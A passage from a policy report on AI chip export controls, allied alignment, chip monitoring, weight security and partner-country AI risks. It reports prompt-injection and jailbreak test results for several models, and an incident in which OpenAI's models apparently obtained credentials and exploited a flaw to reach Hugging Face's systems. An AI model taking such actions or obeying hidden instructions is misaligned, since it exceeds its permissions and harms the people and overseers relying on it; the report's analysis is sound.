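Aarne and Petrie discuss how buyers could come to trust the hardware itself. The designers could publish the security processor's plans, as existing open-source projects do. Published plans can still contain a subtle weakness, and people have long speculated that the US National Security Agency put such weaknesses into two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that rival countries design the system together and justify every choice to one another. If they cannot cooperate that closely, each side could supply its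 own security processor, and the chip would work only if both processors agreed. A third country could then rely on the chip as long as it did not expect the two sides to conspire. Using two processors might raise the cost of the security features from 5 per cent of the chip's cost to 10 per cent.

Joint design would answer the back-door objection better than any assurance Nvidia can give about its own product, but it would take years of cooperation between governments that now distrust each other. For the next few years, a partner country is more likely to be offered a location check run by American companies. The country can accept that check and still refuse an off-switch, because reporting a chip's location does not stop the chip from working.

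### What monitoring can see

Of the five routes to harm, diversion is the easiest to detect. Together, location checks, random returns and inspections could make it hard to remove a large share of the chips from a known site unnoticed. These measures show that a chip is missing, but often not where it went, and by then a buyer in China may already have it.

An auditor can tell from bills and logs how much rented computing power each customer used, but not necessarily whom the customer was working for.

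These methods can hardly detect the theft of model weights or manufacturing know-how, because it changes neither the chips nor the customer list. The company's own security staff might notice the copying.

If the partner country changes sides, it can expel the inspectors and disconnect the chips. Monitoring would at least show that something had happened, and chips with expiring licences would stop working when the licences ran out, if the hardware resisted tampering.

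Harm caused by the partner government is hard to detect because the government can control both the site and inspectors' access to it. Monitoring reveals least about how anyone uses a finished model. The chips' location, the customer's name and the electricity bill can be the same whether a ministry uses the model for permitted work or for surveillance.

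## Do chip-making allies keep to the same restrictions?

The Netherlands and Japan restrict most of the advanced chipmaking machines that the United States restricts, but they still let their companies maintain machines already in China. Taiwan and South Korea mostly keep to the American rules on finished chips, largely because those rules apply to their factories. In the one very large failure, TSMC made processor parts that ended up with Huawei.

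Monitoring exported chips achieves much less if China can make equivalent ones, and the United States cannot prevent that alone. An advanced chip factory needs scanners from ASML in the Netherlands. It also needs equipment from Japan, much of it made by Tokyo Electron, and Japanese photoresist, the light-sensitive film that takes the circuit pattern. A Chinese company without such a factory could order processors from TSMC in Taiwan and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix in South Korea. If any one of these governments allowed sales that the United States forbids, its companies could take the business that American companies gave up.

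### What the allies gain and lose

The cost to the Netherlands falls mainly on ASML. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China accounted for 29.1 per cent of ASML's net sales in 2025 and that the company expects about 20 per cent in 2026. Other figures for 2025 range from 27 to 33 per cent. The highest, from AktienCheck's *ASML Aktie*, probably counts machine sales but not servicing.

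ASML expects to sell China nearly as much in 2026 as in 2025. China's share of its sales is falling mainly because the company expects other customers to buy far more. ASML sold about €32.7 billion of goods and services in 2025, of which China bought roughly €9.5 billion. For 2026 it forecasts sales of €44 billion to €45 billion, according to another AktienCheck article, *ASML Aktie*, and China's expected share of a fifth would be about €9 billion.

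That growth would also partly offset the loss of the Chinese market. ASML's managers expect demand in 2027 and 2028 to exceed what they plan to build, so other customers could take some of the machines meant for China. But those customers could not replace the income ASML earns from servicing machines already in China.

Japan has a similar problem, since China accounted for about two-fifths of Tokyo Electron's sales in the year to March 2025. Taiwan took its main loss in 2020, when TSMC stopped supplying Huawei, which had brought in about 14 per cent of TSMC's revenue in 2019. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix own memory factories in China that need imported machines, and since December 2024 American rules have also limited sales of the fast memory used in AI chips.

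Allies also risk retaliation from China. *New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes the case of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. The Dutch government took control of Nexperia in 2025, partly under American pressure. China retaliated against the company, and the resulting shortages shut down Honda factories in Mexico.

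In return, the allies slow the growth of Chinese competitors and keep access to American parts and software. Countries with acceptable controls can also license their companies' machine sales themselves, without the US government deciding each one.

### How American rules reach foreign factories

The foreign direct product rule lets BIS require licenses for goods made abroad with US technology. BIS has written several versions of it, each for a particular combination of goods and buyers. The version it applied to Huawei in 2020 forced TSMC to stop supplying the company. In October 2022 BIS added versions for advanced chips and supercomputers going to China.

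Two more followed for chipmaking machines in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). A foreign machine of a listed type can fall under American law in three ways:

1. The manufacturer made it directly with certain US technology or software.
2. It comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself a product of such technology.
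3. It contains a part, such as a chip, from a plant of that kind.

The third way has the broadest reach. A modern etching machine contains many chips, and nearly every chip factory uses some American equipment, so BIS tells exporters to treat even one chip in a machine as a warning sign that the machine is covered. The rule has two versions. One applies to any sale of the most advanced machines to China or another arms-embargoed country. The other covers a broader range of equipment, but only for particular Chinese companies on the Entity List.

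Foreign goods are normally exempt from US export law if American parts make up only a small share of their value. BIS has also removed this exemption for listed machines bound for China that contain even one American chip.

The rule largely exempts the allies that matter most. Companies do not need an American licence to ship the most advanced machines from countries on a BIS list, which includes the Netherlands and Japan, or from any country with equivalent controls. The exemption excludes companies with a Chinese parent. ASML can therefore ship a scanner to China from the Netherlands under a Dutch licence alone, but would need an American licence to ship it from a country that is not on the list and lacks equivalent controls.

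### Dutch and Japanese licensing since 2023

Japan began requiring licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment in July 2023. Its rules make exports to 42 friendly countries and territories easier, and do not name China. That September, the Netherlands began requiring licences for ASML's more advanced immersion scanners. These print fine circuits using deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and a film of water, but extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines can print finer ones. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China.

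The Dutch government extended its export licensing to two older immersion lithography models in September 2024 and to more measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. The United States already controlled the two older models in some cases, so the 2024 change partly moved licensing decisions from the US government to the Dutch government.

The main difference is that Dutch and Japanese officials mostly base controls on the type of machine, while BIS also considers the factory. BIS can require a licence for an ordinary machine if the buyer will use it to make advanced chips.

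| | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced machines | Controlled for all of China | Controlled, with no Dutch EUV exports to China |
| Less advanced machines | Controlled for listed companies and advanced factories | Mostly uncontrolled unless the model is listed |
| Servicing in advanced Chinese factories | American toolmakers may not do it | Largely allowed |
| Replacing parts in those factories | American toolmakers may not do it | Largely allowed as part of servicing |

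ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* calls servicing a major gap. Toolmakers keep full-time staff at chip factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. The American companies KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials are not allowed to do this in advanced Chinese factories, but ASML and Tokyo Electron are, even on machines they could no longer sell there. CSIS, however, says the allies have taken significant and often discreet steps to restrict both sales and servicing. Because some of those steps are not public, outsiders can't measure the gap exactly.

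ChinaTalk also says that allied companies earn as much as 25 per cent of their income from servicing machines in China. That cannot be right for ASML, which expects only about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China, including machine sales. The 25 per cent figure may cover servicing worldwide.

### The bill to force alignment

Congress may soon try to close these gaps by law. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act would give allies 150 days to adopt controls comparable to the American ones. If they did not, the Commerce Department would have to impose US controls on their companies through the foreign direct product rule. Zhang reports that the Senate version allows an extension of up to 90 days.

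Republican senator Pete Ricketts, one of the bill's sponsors, says in a statement published by Senate Democrats that China easily gets around controls on particular companies by using front companies. The bill would therefore apply its controls on some machines, including immersion scanners, to all of China. Ricketts also complains that stricter American rules put American companies last, since foreign competitors can keep earning money from customers that American companies must refuse.

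The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April 2026. By early December it was due to go into the annual defence bill with the Chip Security Act. Eastland reports a late concession to toolmakers. An earlier text would have banned them from servicing restricted machines in China, but the new one lets them do so with US permission. How much this helps ASML depends on how often BIS grants permission.

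The bill is less clear about spare parts. An immersion scanner periodically needs a new laser light source, usually from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton. According to ChinaTalk, the bill is too vague to tell whether these companies could still supply one if ASML itself could not work on the machine.

The Dutch government is trying to get the bill removed from the defence package. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament that the bill goes "way too far" and that he would ask the US administration not to enforce it if it passed, according to Stan (2026), in *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage*. *Roundup* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, gives a similar account and adds that ten Dutch lawmakers want the European Commission to publicly reject the bill's reach into other countries.

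Even with the extension, the Senate bill would give allies about eight months, less time than they took to follow the American controls of October 2022. Japan's licence requirements took effect more than nine months after those controls, and the Dutch ones almost eleven months after. If the bill became law at the end of December, allies would have until late May 2027, or late August with the extension.

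### The TSMC dies that reached Huawei

In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B, an AI processor, and found a die made by TSMC. A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since September 2020. TSMC had recently stopped deliveries to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the die. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

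The number of dies is an estimate. Government sources told CSIS in early 2025 that TSMC had made more than two million and that Huawei had all of them. Lennart Heim, then at RAND, put the number of chips matching Sophgo's design at nearly three million. In April 2025, Reuters reported that TSMC might face a penalty of $1 billion or more after a US investigation.

Two million dies are a lot of computing power. Huawei's later Ascend 910C joins two of them and performs about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, against 990 trillion for an H100. If Huawei packaged every die successfully and found enough memory, it would have

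2,000,000 ÷ 2 × 800 ÷ 990 ≈ 810,000 H100-equivalents

Some dies fail during packaging, so the real figure must be lower. Even so, this one case may have supplied about as much computing power as all the chip smuggling into China up to the end of 2025, which Epoch AI estimates at 663,000 H100-equivalents. It did not require smuggling finished American chips, and data centre inspections would not have revealed the orders.

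### What a foundry must now presume

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) responded in January 2025 with a rule on the checks that foundries must make. Until then, foundries had largely relied on what customers said their chips could do. A chip with more than 50 billion transistors and fast memory counted as a warning sign, but BIS found that chips with fewer transistors could still exceed the legal limits. A customer could also order dies of 45 billion transistors each and have another company package two together. Contracts sometimes barred the foundry from examining the design file, and even a foundry that saw the file might struggle to work out the chip's performance.

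The rule therefore reverses the burden of proof. A foundry must presume that a processor falls under the strictest part of entry 3A090 if it is made with a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, or with the three-dimensional transistors used in advanced chips. The foundry knows its own process, so the customer can't mislead it on that point. As written in 2025, the rule gave three ways to overcome the presumption:

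1. An approved or authorized designer vouches for the chip's performance.
2. The foundry packages the chip itself and confirms that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors.
3. An approved packager confirms the same count.

BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek, and 24 packagers. "Authorized" designers, a provisional group, must be headquartered in Taiwan or a country in one of two favoured groups, A:1 and A:5, and have no Chinese parent. They must also give information about themselves to the foundry, which passes it to BIS every quarter. The form includes questions about, for example, whether a shipping agent is listed as the final destination or a customer is paying too much.

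The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had planned to require these designers to apply for full approval by April 2026. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the deadline to 31 December 2026. After that date, a designer keeps its provisional status only if it has applied, and only for 180 days after applying. A designer that applied on the last day would lose that status at the end of June 2027 unless BIS had approved it by then.

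The January 2025 rule relied on the worldwide licence requirement in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS stopped enforcing four months later. After that, a foundry might have had to presume that a chip was controlled but needed no licence to send it to many countries. The November 2026 rule has its own worldwide licence requirement, which applies to foundries and packagers for certain chips whose designer is neither approved nor authorized. Holland & Knight explain that the rule also gives them fewer ways to overcome the presumption that a chip is controlled.

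Israel belongs to neither favoured group, so its designers cannot become authorized. If an Israeli start-up orders an advanced AI chip from TSMC, TSMC may now need a licence before delivering it, even to Tel Aviv. Only designers with full approval avoid this, and Holland & Knight expect immediate disruption for the rest. The UAE meets the country test because BIS moved it to group A:5 in July. BIS trusts the favoured countries partly because they belong to international export-control regimes or have the legal power to control the goods, but this is weak evidence about any individual company. A front company in an accepted country could still lie on the form, although BIS would have its name.

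### Stolen methods and a reported Chinese scanner

Licences do not stop an employee from taking a factory's methods to a competitor. In February 2025 a Seoul court sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for passing memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese memory maker. That December, South Korean prosecutors charged ten more people with allegedly leaking newer Samsung technology to the same company. The prosecutors said one of the ten had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand, which would leave no trace on a computer network.

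An older Taiwanese case shows how hard it is to prove that the company receiving stolen secrets took part in the theft. In 2020 a court in Taiwan convicted employees of the foundry UMC over secrets taken from the American company Micron. UMC pleaded guilty in the United States that year and paid $60 million. In 2024 an American judge acquitted the alleged beneficiary, UMC's partner Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese state-backed chipmaker.

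Alleged theft of chip technology can also involve rivals from allied countries. In August 2025 Taiwanese prosecutors charged three engineers with stealing TSMC's most advanced manufacturing process. One had left TSMC for Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company, and prosecutors said he wanted the information to help his new employer win orders. They asked for a sentence of up to 14 years. Tokyo Electron said it had found no evidence that it had passed the information to others.

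Know-how from former ASML engineers may also have helped China towards its own EUV scanner. In December 2025 Reuters, citing unnamed sources, reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with their help. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. According to the report, the government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. A machine that produces EUV light is still far from one that can print chips reliably in a factory.

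### CoCom and Wassenaar

Western countries jointly restricted sales to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994 through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). It had 17 members by the end, and any of them could block an exception for another member's sale.

CoCom's best-known failure involved companies from two allied countries. In the early 1980s, Japan's Toshiba Machine sold the Soviet Union large milling machines that could shape submarine propellers, and Norway's Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled them. The exporters described the machines as simpler models that the rules allowed. CoCom learned of the sale from an employee of a trading company involved in it, after the machines had been delivered. Congress later barred the two companies from some American business, and Japan strengthened its export law.

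American officials blamed the machines for quieter Soviet submarines, but the submarines had started getting quieter before the machines arrived. There is stronger evidence for the deception than for the damage. The deception resembled the TSMC case because the authorities depended on the seller's description of the goods.

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is looser. Its 42 members, which do not include Taiwan, agree on lists of sensitive goods, but each decides what to export and none can veto another's sales. Changing the lists requires every member's consent, including Russia's. In 2022 and 2023, while under sanctions for invading Ukraine, Russia blocked proposals that covered chipmaking equipment and quantum computers.

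Members responded by writing similar controls into their own laws. The Netherlands did so for chipmaking machines and Spain for quantum computers, and Britain, Canada and others followed with their own. Since 2023, the Dutch and Japanese governments have controlled goods that Wassenaar does not, which contradicts CSIS's claim that they cannot. EU law also lets member states add national controls for public security. CSIS is more convincing when it says that wider controls would take a lot of legal and political work.

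### A smaller group of suppliers

Because so few countries supply the equipment, some people want them to form their own regime. In 2022, Kevin Wolf, a former head of US export-control policy, and Emily Weinstein proposed a successor to CoCom in which like-minded technology producers would agree on controls beyond Wassenaar's lists. For chipmaking, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands could agree on one list of machines and the same servicing rules, and South Korea and Taiwan could join for memory and processors. Russia would have no vote, and toolmakers in one member country would not lose sales to those in another with looser controls.

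European governments would worry about being singled out. EU members license exports themselves, so China could punish the Netherlands alone for a decision that benefits the whole group. CSIS also doubts that BIS could negotiate the details, since it has lost experienced staff, cut back contact with foreign governments and restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings. CSIS warns that cutting off the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC, which depend on ASML's machines, would raise memory prices during a severe shortage. Those prices rose by about 90 per cent in the first quarter of 2026.

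ChinaTalk replies that Washington has been negotiating with both governments for years, and that they already tolerate American rules against smuggling banned machines through other countries. It considers the loss to ASML commercial, since banning sales to China would not endanger the Netherlands. The Dutch government disagrees and says its security and sovereignty are at stake. An agreement to share the cost of Chinese retaliation would address part of that objection, but the MATCH Act's threat would not address it.

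The United States has tried before to force its allies to follow its restrictions, and failed. In 1982 President Reagan ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their companies to carry on, and Reagan withdrew the sanctions within months.

The United States has more leverage over chipmaking, because ASML needs American components, including light sources from Cymer in San Diego. Washington could punish forbidden servicing with fines or by cutting off those parts. But TSMC needs ASML's scanners to make Nvidia's processors, so a long cutoff would also stop the American companies that the controls are meant to keep ahead.

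## What dangers arise inside partner countries?

Dangers can arise inside a partner country even if every chip stays where it is licensed to be. The government may use AI for harm, or a local developer may publish a capable model with weak safeguards. An intruder may steal a model's weights, or an enemy may attack a data centre. The evidence for these dangers varies a lot in quality. Iranian drones hit Gulf data centres in March 2026, and the owner has described the damage. But the most serious allegation against a Gulf company rests on unnamed sources, and developers in partner countries did much of the safety testing of their own models.

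### G42 and Huawei

Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed al-Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser, chairs G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company. This makes it hard to separate the company's conduct from the state's.

In November 2023 the New York Times reported that Huawei had provided G42's technology infrastructure and that the CIA had issued a classified report on G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao. Fortune (2023) notes that the newspaper relied on officials speaking on background, who said the Biden administration had pressed G42 to cut its ties with Chinese companies. According to The Circuit's *G42 CEO hits back at allegations*, Xiao responded at a conference in Abu Dhabi that G42 had frameworks to protect data, but he gave no details.

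About a week later, G42 announced that it would stop using Chinese hardware suppliers. "We cannot work with both sides," Xiao said, according to Fortune (2023). In June 2024, the White House adviser Tarun Chhabra welcomed Microsoft's investment in G42 because it had pushed out Huawei, Fortune (2024) reports. American pressure evidently changed whose equipment G42 bought, but it could not take back anything G42 had already shared.

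A more serious allegation followed in October 2025. Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles* summarises a Financial Times report that US intelligence agencies learned in 2022 that technology from G42 had reached China through Huawei. China allegedly used the technology, which is said to have included software that optimises a missile's flight, to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. US officials reportedly believe the upgrade would give Chinese fighters more time to target American ones in a war over Taiwan.

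G42 called the claims "false and defamatory", according to The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025). The Financial Times itself said it was unclear whether G42 knew that the Chinese military would use the technology, and the UAE may not have broken any law. The Week connects the allegation to PL-15s that Pakistan used against India in 2025, but China may not have included the upgrade in the missiles it exports.

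The alleged transfer came before G42 dropped its Chinese suppliers, so even if it happened, it does not show that the company broke its later promises. The allegation also illustrates a limit of chip monitoring, which cannot detect software leaving a country.

The United States also uses AI in its national-security agencies, but American officials worry more about the same use in the Gulf because the results could reach China and they would be less likely to find out if that happened. A Chinese port project near Abu Dhabi lends some support to the second concern. In 2021 the Biden administration, suspecting a military purpose, pressed the UAE to halt the project, and Middle East Eye reports that leaked intelligence from 2023 suggested construction was continuing.

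A model's safeguards offer little protection against a government that holds its weights. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, explains that anyone with the weights can often easily undo the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

### What any state can already download

The danger a new open-weight model adds depends on what attackers can already get. Kimi K3 is a useful point of comparison because Moonshot has published its weights, as TechInformed confirms. Shortly before the weights were published, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking capabilities.

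*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports two tests. The first, ExploitBench, uses 41 real flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a flaw and tries to turn it into a working attack, in stages that range from triggering the faulty code to running any program on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, ahead of the 24 per cent scored by GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model. But it never reached the final stage, which the strongest closed models reached for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

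The second test is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven.

One success in ten is a rough measurement, since it is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. Even a low rate could be useful to an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance, 20 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

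1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

Attempts are cheap. AISI estimates that a full run on this network costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. A real company would be harder to attack repeatedly, because its staff might notice the first failed attempt. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The testers also deliberately built in a way through the network and gave the model its initial access.

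Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. The American models ran with some safeguards switched off so that the testers could measure their full ability. Ordinary customers would therefore get less help from these models than the scores suggest.

AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with closed models and found that they were four to seven months behind in hacking skills, down from a gap of six to ten months in 2025. Defenders therefore have a few months to prepare before anyone can download a model with similar skills. AISI cautions that open-weight models may not match the most recent jumps in closed models as quickly, and that its results apply only to hacking. They don't show how much a downloadable model would help someone make biological weapons.

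### Tests of models made in partner countries

The most detailed safety results for a Gulf model are the developer's own. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi describes six open models. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, uses 23.6 billion of them for each token, and trained on about 17 trillion tokens before its final tuning. By the same rule of thumb as for the Korean A.X K1, that took

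6 × 23.6 × 10⁹ × 17 × 10¹² ≈ 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations

This is about an eighth of Belfield's estimate for GPT-4. A cluster of 758 H100s, the size at which BIS's new data-centre control begins, could train such a model in about three months. Limits on very large clusters would not prevent a partner from doing so.

The university tested the models on 16,458 prompts and used an OpenAI model to judge their responses. The largest K2-Horizon model scored 0.976 out of 1 for refusing openly harmful requests, but only 0.760 for refusing to help with cyberattacks. *K2-Think* (2025), a paper on an earlier model from the same family, had already noted "significant room for improvement" in this area.

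The judge graded only final answers, so it could miss harmful content in the model's written reasoning, which anyone running the model can read. *K2-V2* (2025), which describes the model's direct predecessor, had listed mismatches between that model's reasoning and its final answer as a known fault.

The university also gave K2-Horizon and three Chinese models control of a browser, files and a command line inside a sealed test environment. The table shows how often each model gave no usable help with a malicious task and how often it completed a harmless one.

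| Tasks | K2-Horizon | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All malicious tasks (254) | 58.3% | 65.4% | 71.6% | 58.7% |
| Direct harmful requests (194) | 66.0% | 74.7% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Harmful instructions hidden in a web page, file or tool output (40) | 37.5% | 40.0% | 55.0% | 40.0% |
| Harmless tasks completed (57) | 86.0% | 89.5% | 77.2% | 86.0% |

Hidden instructions mainly endanger whoever uses the model. If a ministry let K2-Horizon sort its email, an outsider could send a message with a hidden instruction to forward confidential files. In tests of this risk, harmful instructions led to harm 62.5 per cent of the time. The university advises keeping a person in charge of important actions and does not support unattended use. Its tests do not cover help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and they measure the model's willingness to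 help more than its skill at hacking.

South Korea's SK Telecom tested its newer model, A.X K2, on 224 Korean prompts that its staff had written to get around the safeguards. According to *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the prompts succeeded 12.1 per cent of the time when the model answered directly and 33.9 per cent when it reasoned at length first. The rates for the earlier A.X K1 were 59.4 and 65.2 per cent, so the safeguards improved greatly between versions, although the same staff built the model and chose the test.

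*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) offers a more independent comparison. The team, which includes a researcher from South Korea's AI Safety Institute, wrote 450 prompts for each of ten countries. The prompts are in the local language and often about local crimes, such as a fraud based on Korea's system of housing deposits. Every prompt had already worked on at least one other model, so the test is hard.

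The French model Mistral Large 3 gave at least partial help in 98.8 per cent of cases. The American models ranged from 2.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 92 per cent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. A developer's nationality evidently does not reliably predict how well its model resists misuse. An earlier academic test, *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs* (2025), got harmful output from an older Mistral model with 56.8 per cent of its disguised prompts.

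Choi and colleagues also tested 27 national models, including the UAE's Falcon-H1 and K2-Think V2 and South Korea's EXAONE. Attacks succeeded at least 35 per cent of the time on 20 of them. Four of the other seven gave irrelevant or incoherent replies more often than they refused. Such a model may seem safe because it does not understand the request, and a more capable successor could lose that protection.

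None of these tests measures whether partner-made models can write a new exploit or help someone make a pathogen. A joint assessment like the one for Kimi K3 would cover writing exploits, but helping to make pathogens would need a separate test.

### What one more developer adds

Someone looking for a free hacking tool can already download Kimi K3. Another open-weight model adds little danger unless it is more capable, cheaper to run, or better at something specific, such as writing convincing scams in Korean. The strength of a model's safeguards matters less when its weights are open, because users can often remove them.

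K2-Horizon is probably worse at hacking than Kimi K3. Its developer compares the largest K2-Horizon model with GLM-5.2 on coding and similar work, and GLM-5.2 did worse than Kimi K3 in both hacking tests. But this is an inference from general benchmarks, and skill at ordinary programming does not exactly predict skill at breaking into systems.

The extra risk would be much greater if a national developer caught up with the closed models and published its model's weights. Suppose, using an invented figure, that five developers each had a 5 per cent chance a year of releasing or leaking a model clearly more dangerous than anything available for download. If the chances were independent, the probability that at least one did so in a given year would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. With six developers it would be about 26 per cent, and with seventeen about 58 per cent. The small risk added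 by each developer would therefore accumulate under a policy of encouraging many. This calculation applies only to developers at the frontier, which partner countries do not yet have.

The university in Abu Dhabi also publishes its training data, its code and 380 intermediate versions of the models. Outsiders can use these to study how unsafe behaviour develops, which closed developers rarely allow. Other teams can use them to build their own models more cheaply.

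American developers currently have the more dangerous models, and they have had serious accidents with them. Woodward and Rogoyski report that OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face's systems in July 2026 by obtaining login credentials and finding a previously unknown software flaw. The following month, Meta said its AI had hacked another company. A weaker model would be less likely to escape a test environment on its own. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that any organisation can practise containment without owning a frontier model, so a partner country could learn to do it before its models become that capable.

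### Theft of weights

Model theft is a concern when an American company runs a closed model in a partner's data centre, or when a partner trains a model that it wants to keep secret. It is not a concern for K2-Horizon, which is free to download.

RAND's five-level scale, the one Belfield cites, ranks an AI developer's security by the strongest attacker it could probably stop.

| Level | Attackers the developer could probably stop |
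|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hacking agencies |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

This security depends partly on how fast data can leave a site. The weights of the largest K2-Horizon model take up 758 gigabytes, which an intruder with a connection of 10 gigabits a second could copy in about ten minutes. Answering users' questions takes far less outgoing data, so the operator could cap the traffic. At one megabyte a second, the same theft would take almost nine days, which gives guards and software much longer to detect it. A cap would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a storage drive.

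Little public information shows how Gulf data centres would rank on this scale. The Commerce Department has not published the security terms of the Gulf licences, and Xiao's assurance in 2023 was too general to help. American developers are not a high standard for comparison, since none had reached level 3 in 2024. But unlike a site in the United States, a site abroad is exposed to a foreign government that can order local staff to let its agents in. Keeping that government out would take close to level 5 security, along with protection against people with physical access to the machines.

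Every additional site that holds a copy of a model's weights gives thieves another target, whatever country it is in. An American developer could reduce the danger by running its older models in the Gulf and keeping its newest ones in the United States, but that would give partners less of what they want.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centres

Before sunrise on 1 March 2026, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the UAE owned by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* reports that debris from a nearby strike damaged a third AWS site in Bahrain the same morning. The strikes followed a major American and Israeli assault on Iran.

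AWS reported that the Iranian drone strikes caused structural damage, disrupted power and led to water damage from firefighting, according to Fortune (2026). About 60 of its services in the region were disrupted, according to The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services*. Kahn (2026) reports that the outages affected banking and payments. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which studies data-centre reliability and called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of that size. The article also reports that Iran confirmed targeting Amazon's infrastructure.

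Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so that customers can keep a backup in case one fails. The strikes took two of the UAE's three zones offline at once. A bank with copies in both would have needed another elsewhere, such as in Europe, to keep access to its data. This is a problem for sovereign clouds, which are meant to keep government data inside the country. To protect its data from both foreign courts and drone strikes, a government may need to keep an encrypted copy abroad and hold the only key.

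A drone strike that destroys chips harms their owner and users, but whoever seizes a data centre gets working chips, and perhaps model weights too if the operator has not encrypted them or erased them in time.

War also interferes with location checks and inspections. An operator could sell chips and claim that a drone had destroyed them, and BIS might have to wait for the rubble to be cleared before it could count what was left.

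Shahed drones launched from Iran cannot reach data centres in Virginia, so American sites are clearly safer from this danger. Partners can fairly point out that hosting American companies also puts them at risk. The damaged buildings in the UAE belonged to an American company, and the attack came during a war that the United States had helped to start. BIS still eased the UAE's access to American chips four months after the strikes.

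## Do restrictions slow a rival, or speed up its substitutes?

American chip controls have probably both slowed China and sped up its development of substitutes. China has a small share of the world's AI computing power and its companies are short of chips, yet Huawei's AI chip shipments nearly doubled in a year. Nobody has shown how much the controls contributed to the shortage or to Huawei's growth. The claim that partner countries will turn to Chinese suppliers is easier to check. Few seem to have bought Chinese AI chips so far, and Huawei says it has few to spare.

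Supporters of restricting supply predict that it will delay Chinese developers, because a developer with fewer and weaker chips can run fewer experiments, train smaller models and serve fewer users. Supporters of wide supply predict that controls will protect Huawei's home market, and that Huawei will use the profits to develop better chips and later sell them to partners. Supporters of conditional sales expect partners to accept the terms because the alternatives are worse. Partner governments that want independence expect to rely less on any supplier that has shown it will cut them off.

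Restrictions could both slow a rival and speed up its substitutes, since the delay starts at once and a chip industry takes years to build. The delay should matter most to anyone who expects the most dangerous AI systems within three years, though a stronger Huawei might matter more over fifteen.

### Why the effect is hard to measure

Nobody can observe how China's chip industry would have developed without controls. The Chinese government adopted Made in China 2025, a plan for technological self-reliance, seven years before the main American chip controls of October 2022, so some of Huawei's growth would have happened anyway.

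The rules have also changed too often for a clean comparison of before and after. The first Trump administration mostly targeted particular companies, such as Huawei, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The controls of 2022 covered whole classes of chips, and BIS tightened them in 2023 and 2024. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts how the second Trump administration stopped sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with those controls, in April 2025 and allowed sales again three months later. A Chinese company planning a data centre has to guess what the rule will be in two years, so even a ban that Washington withdraws can push it towards Huawei.

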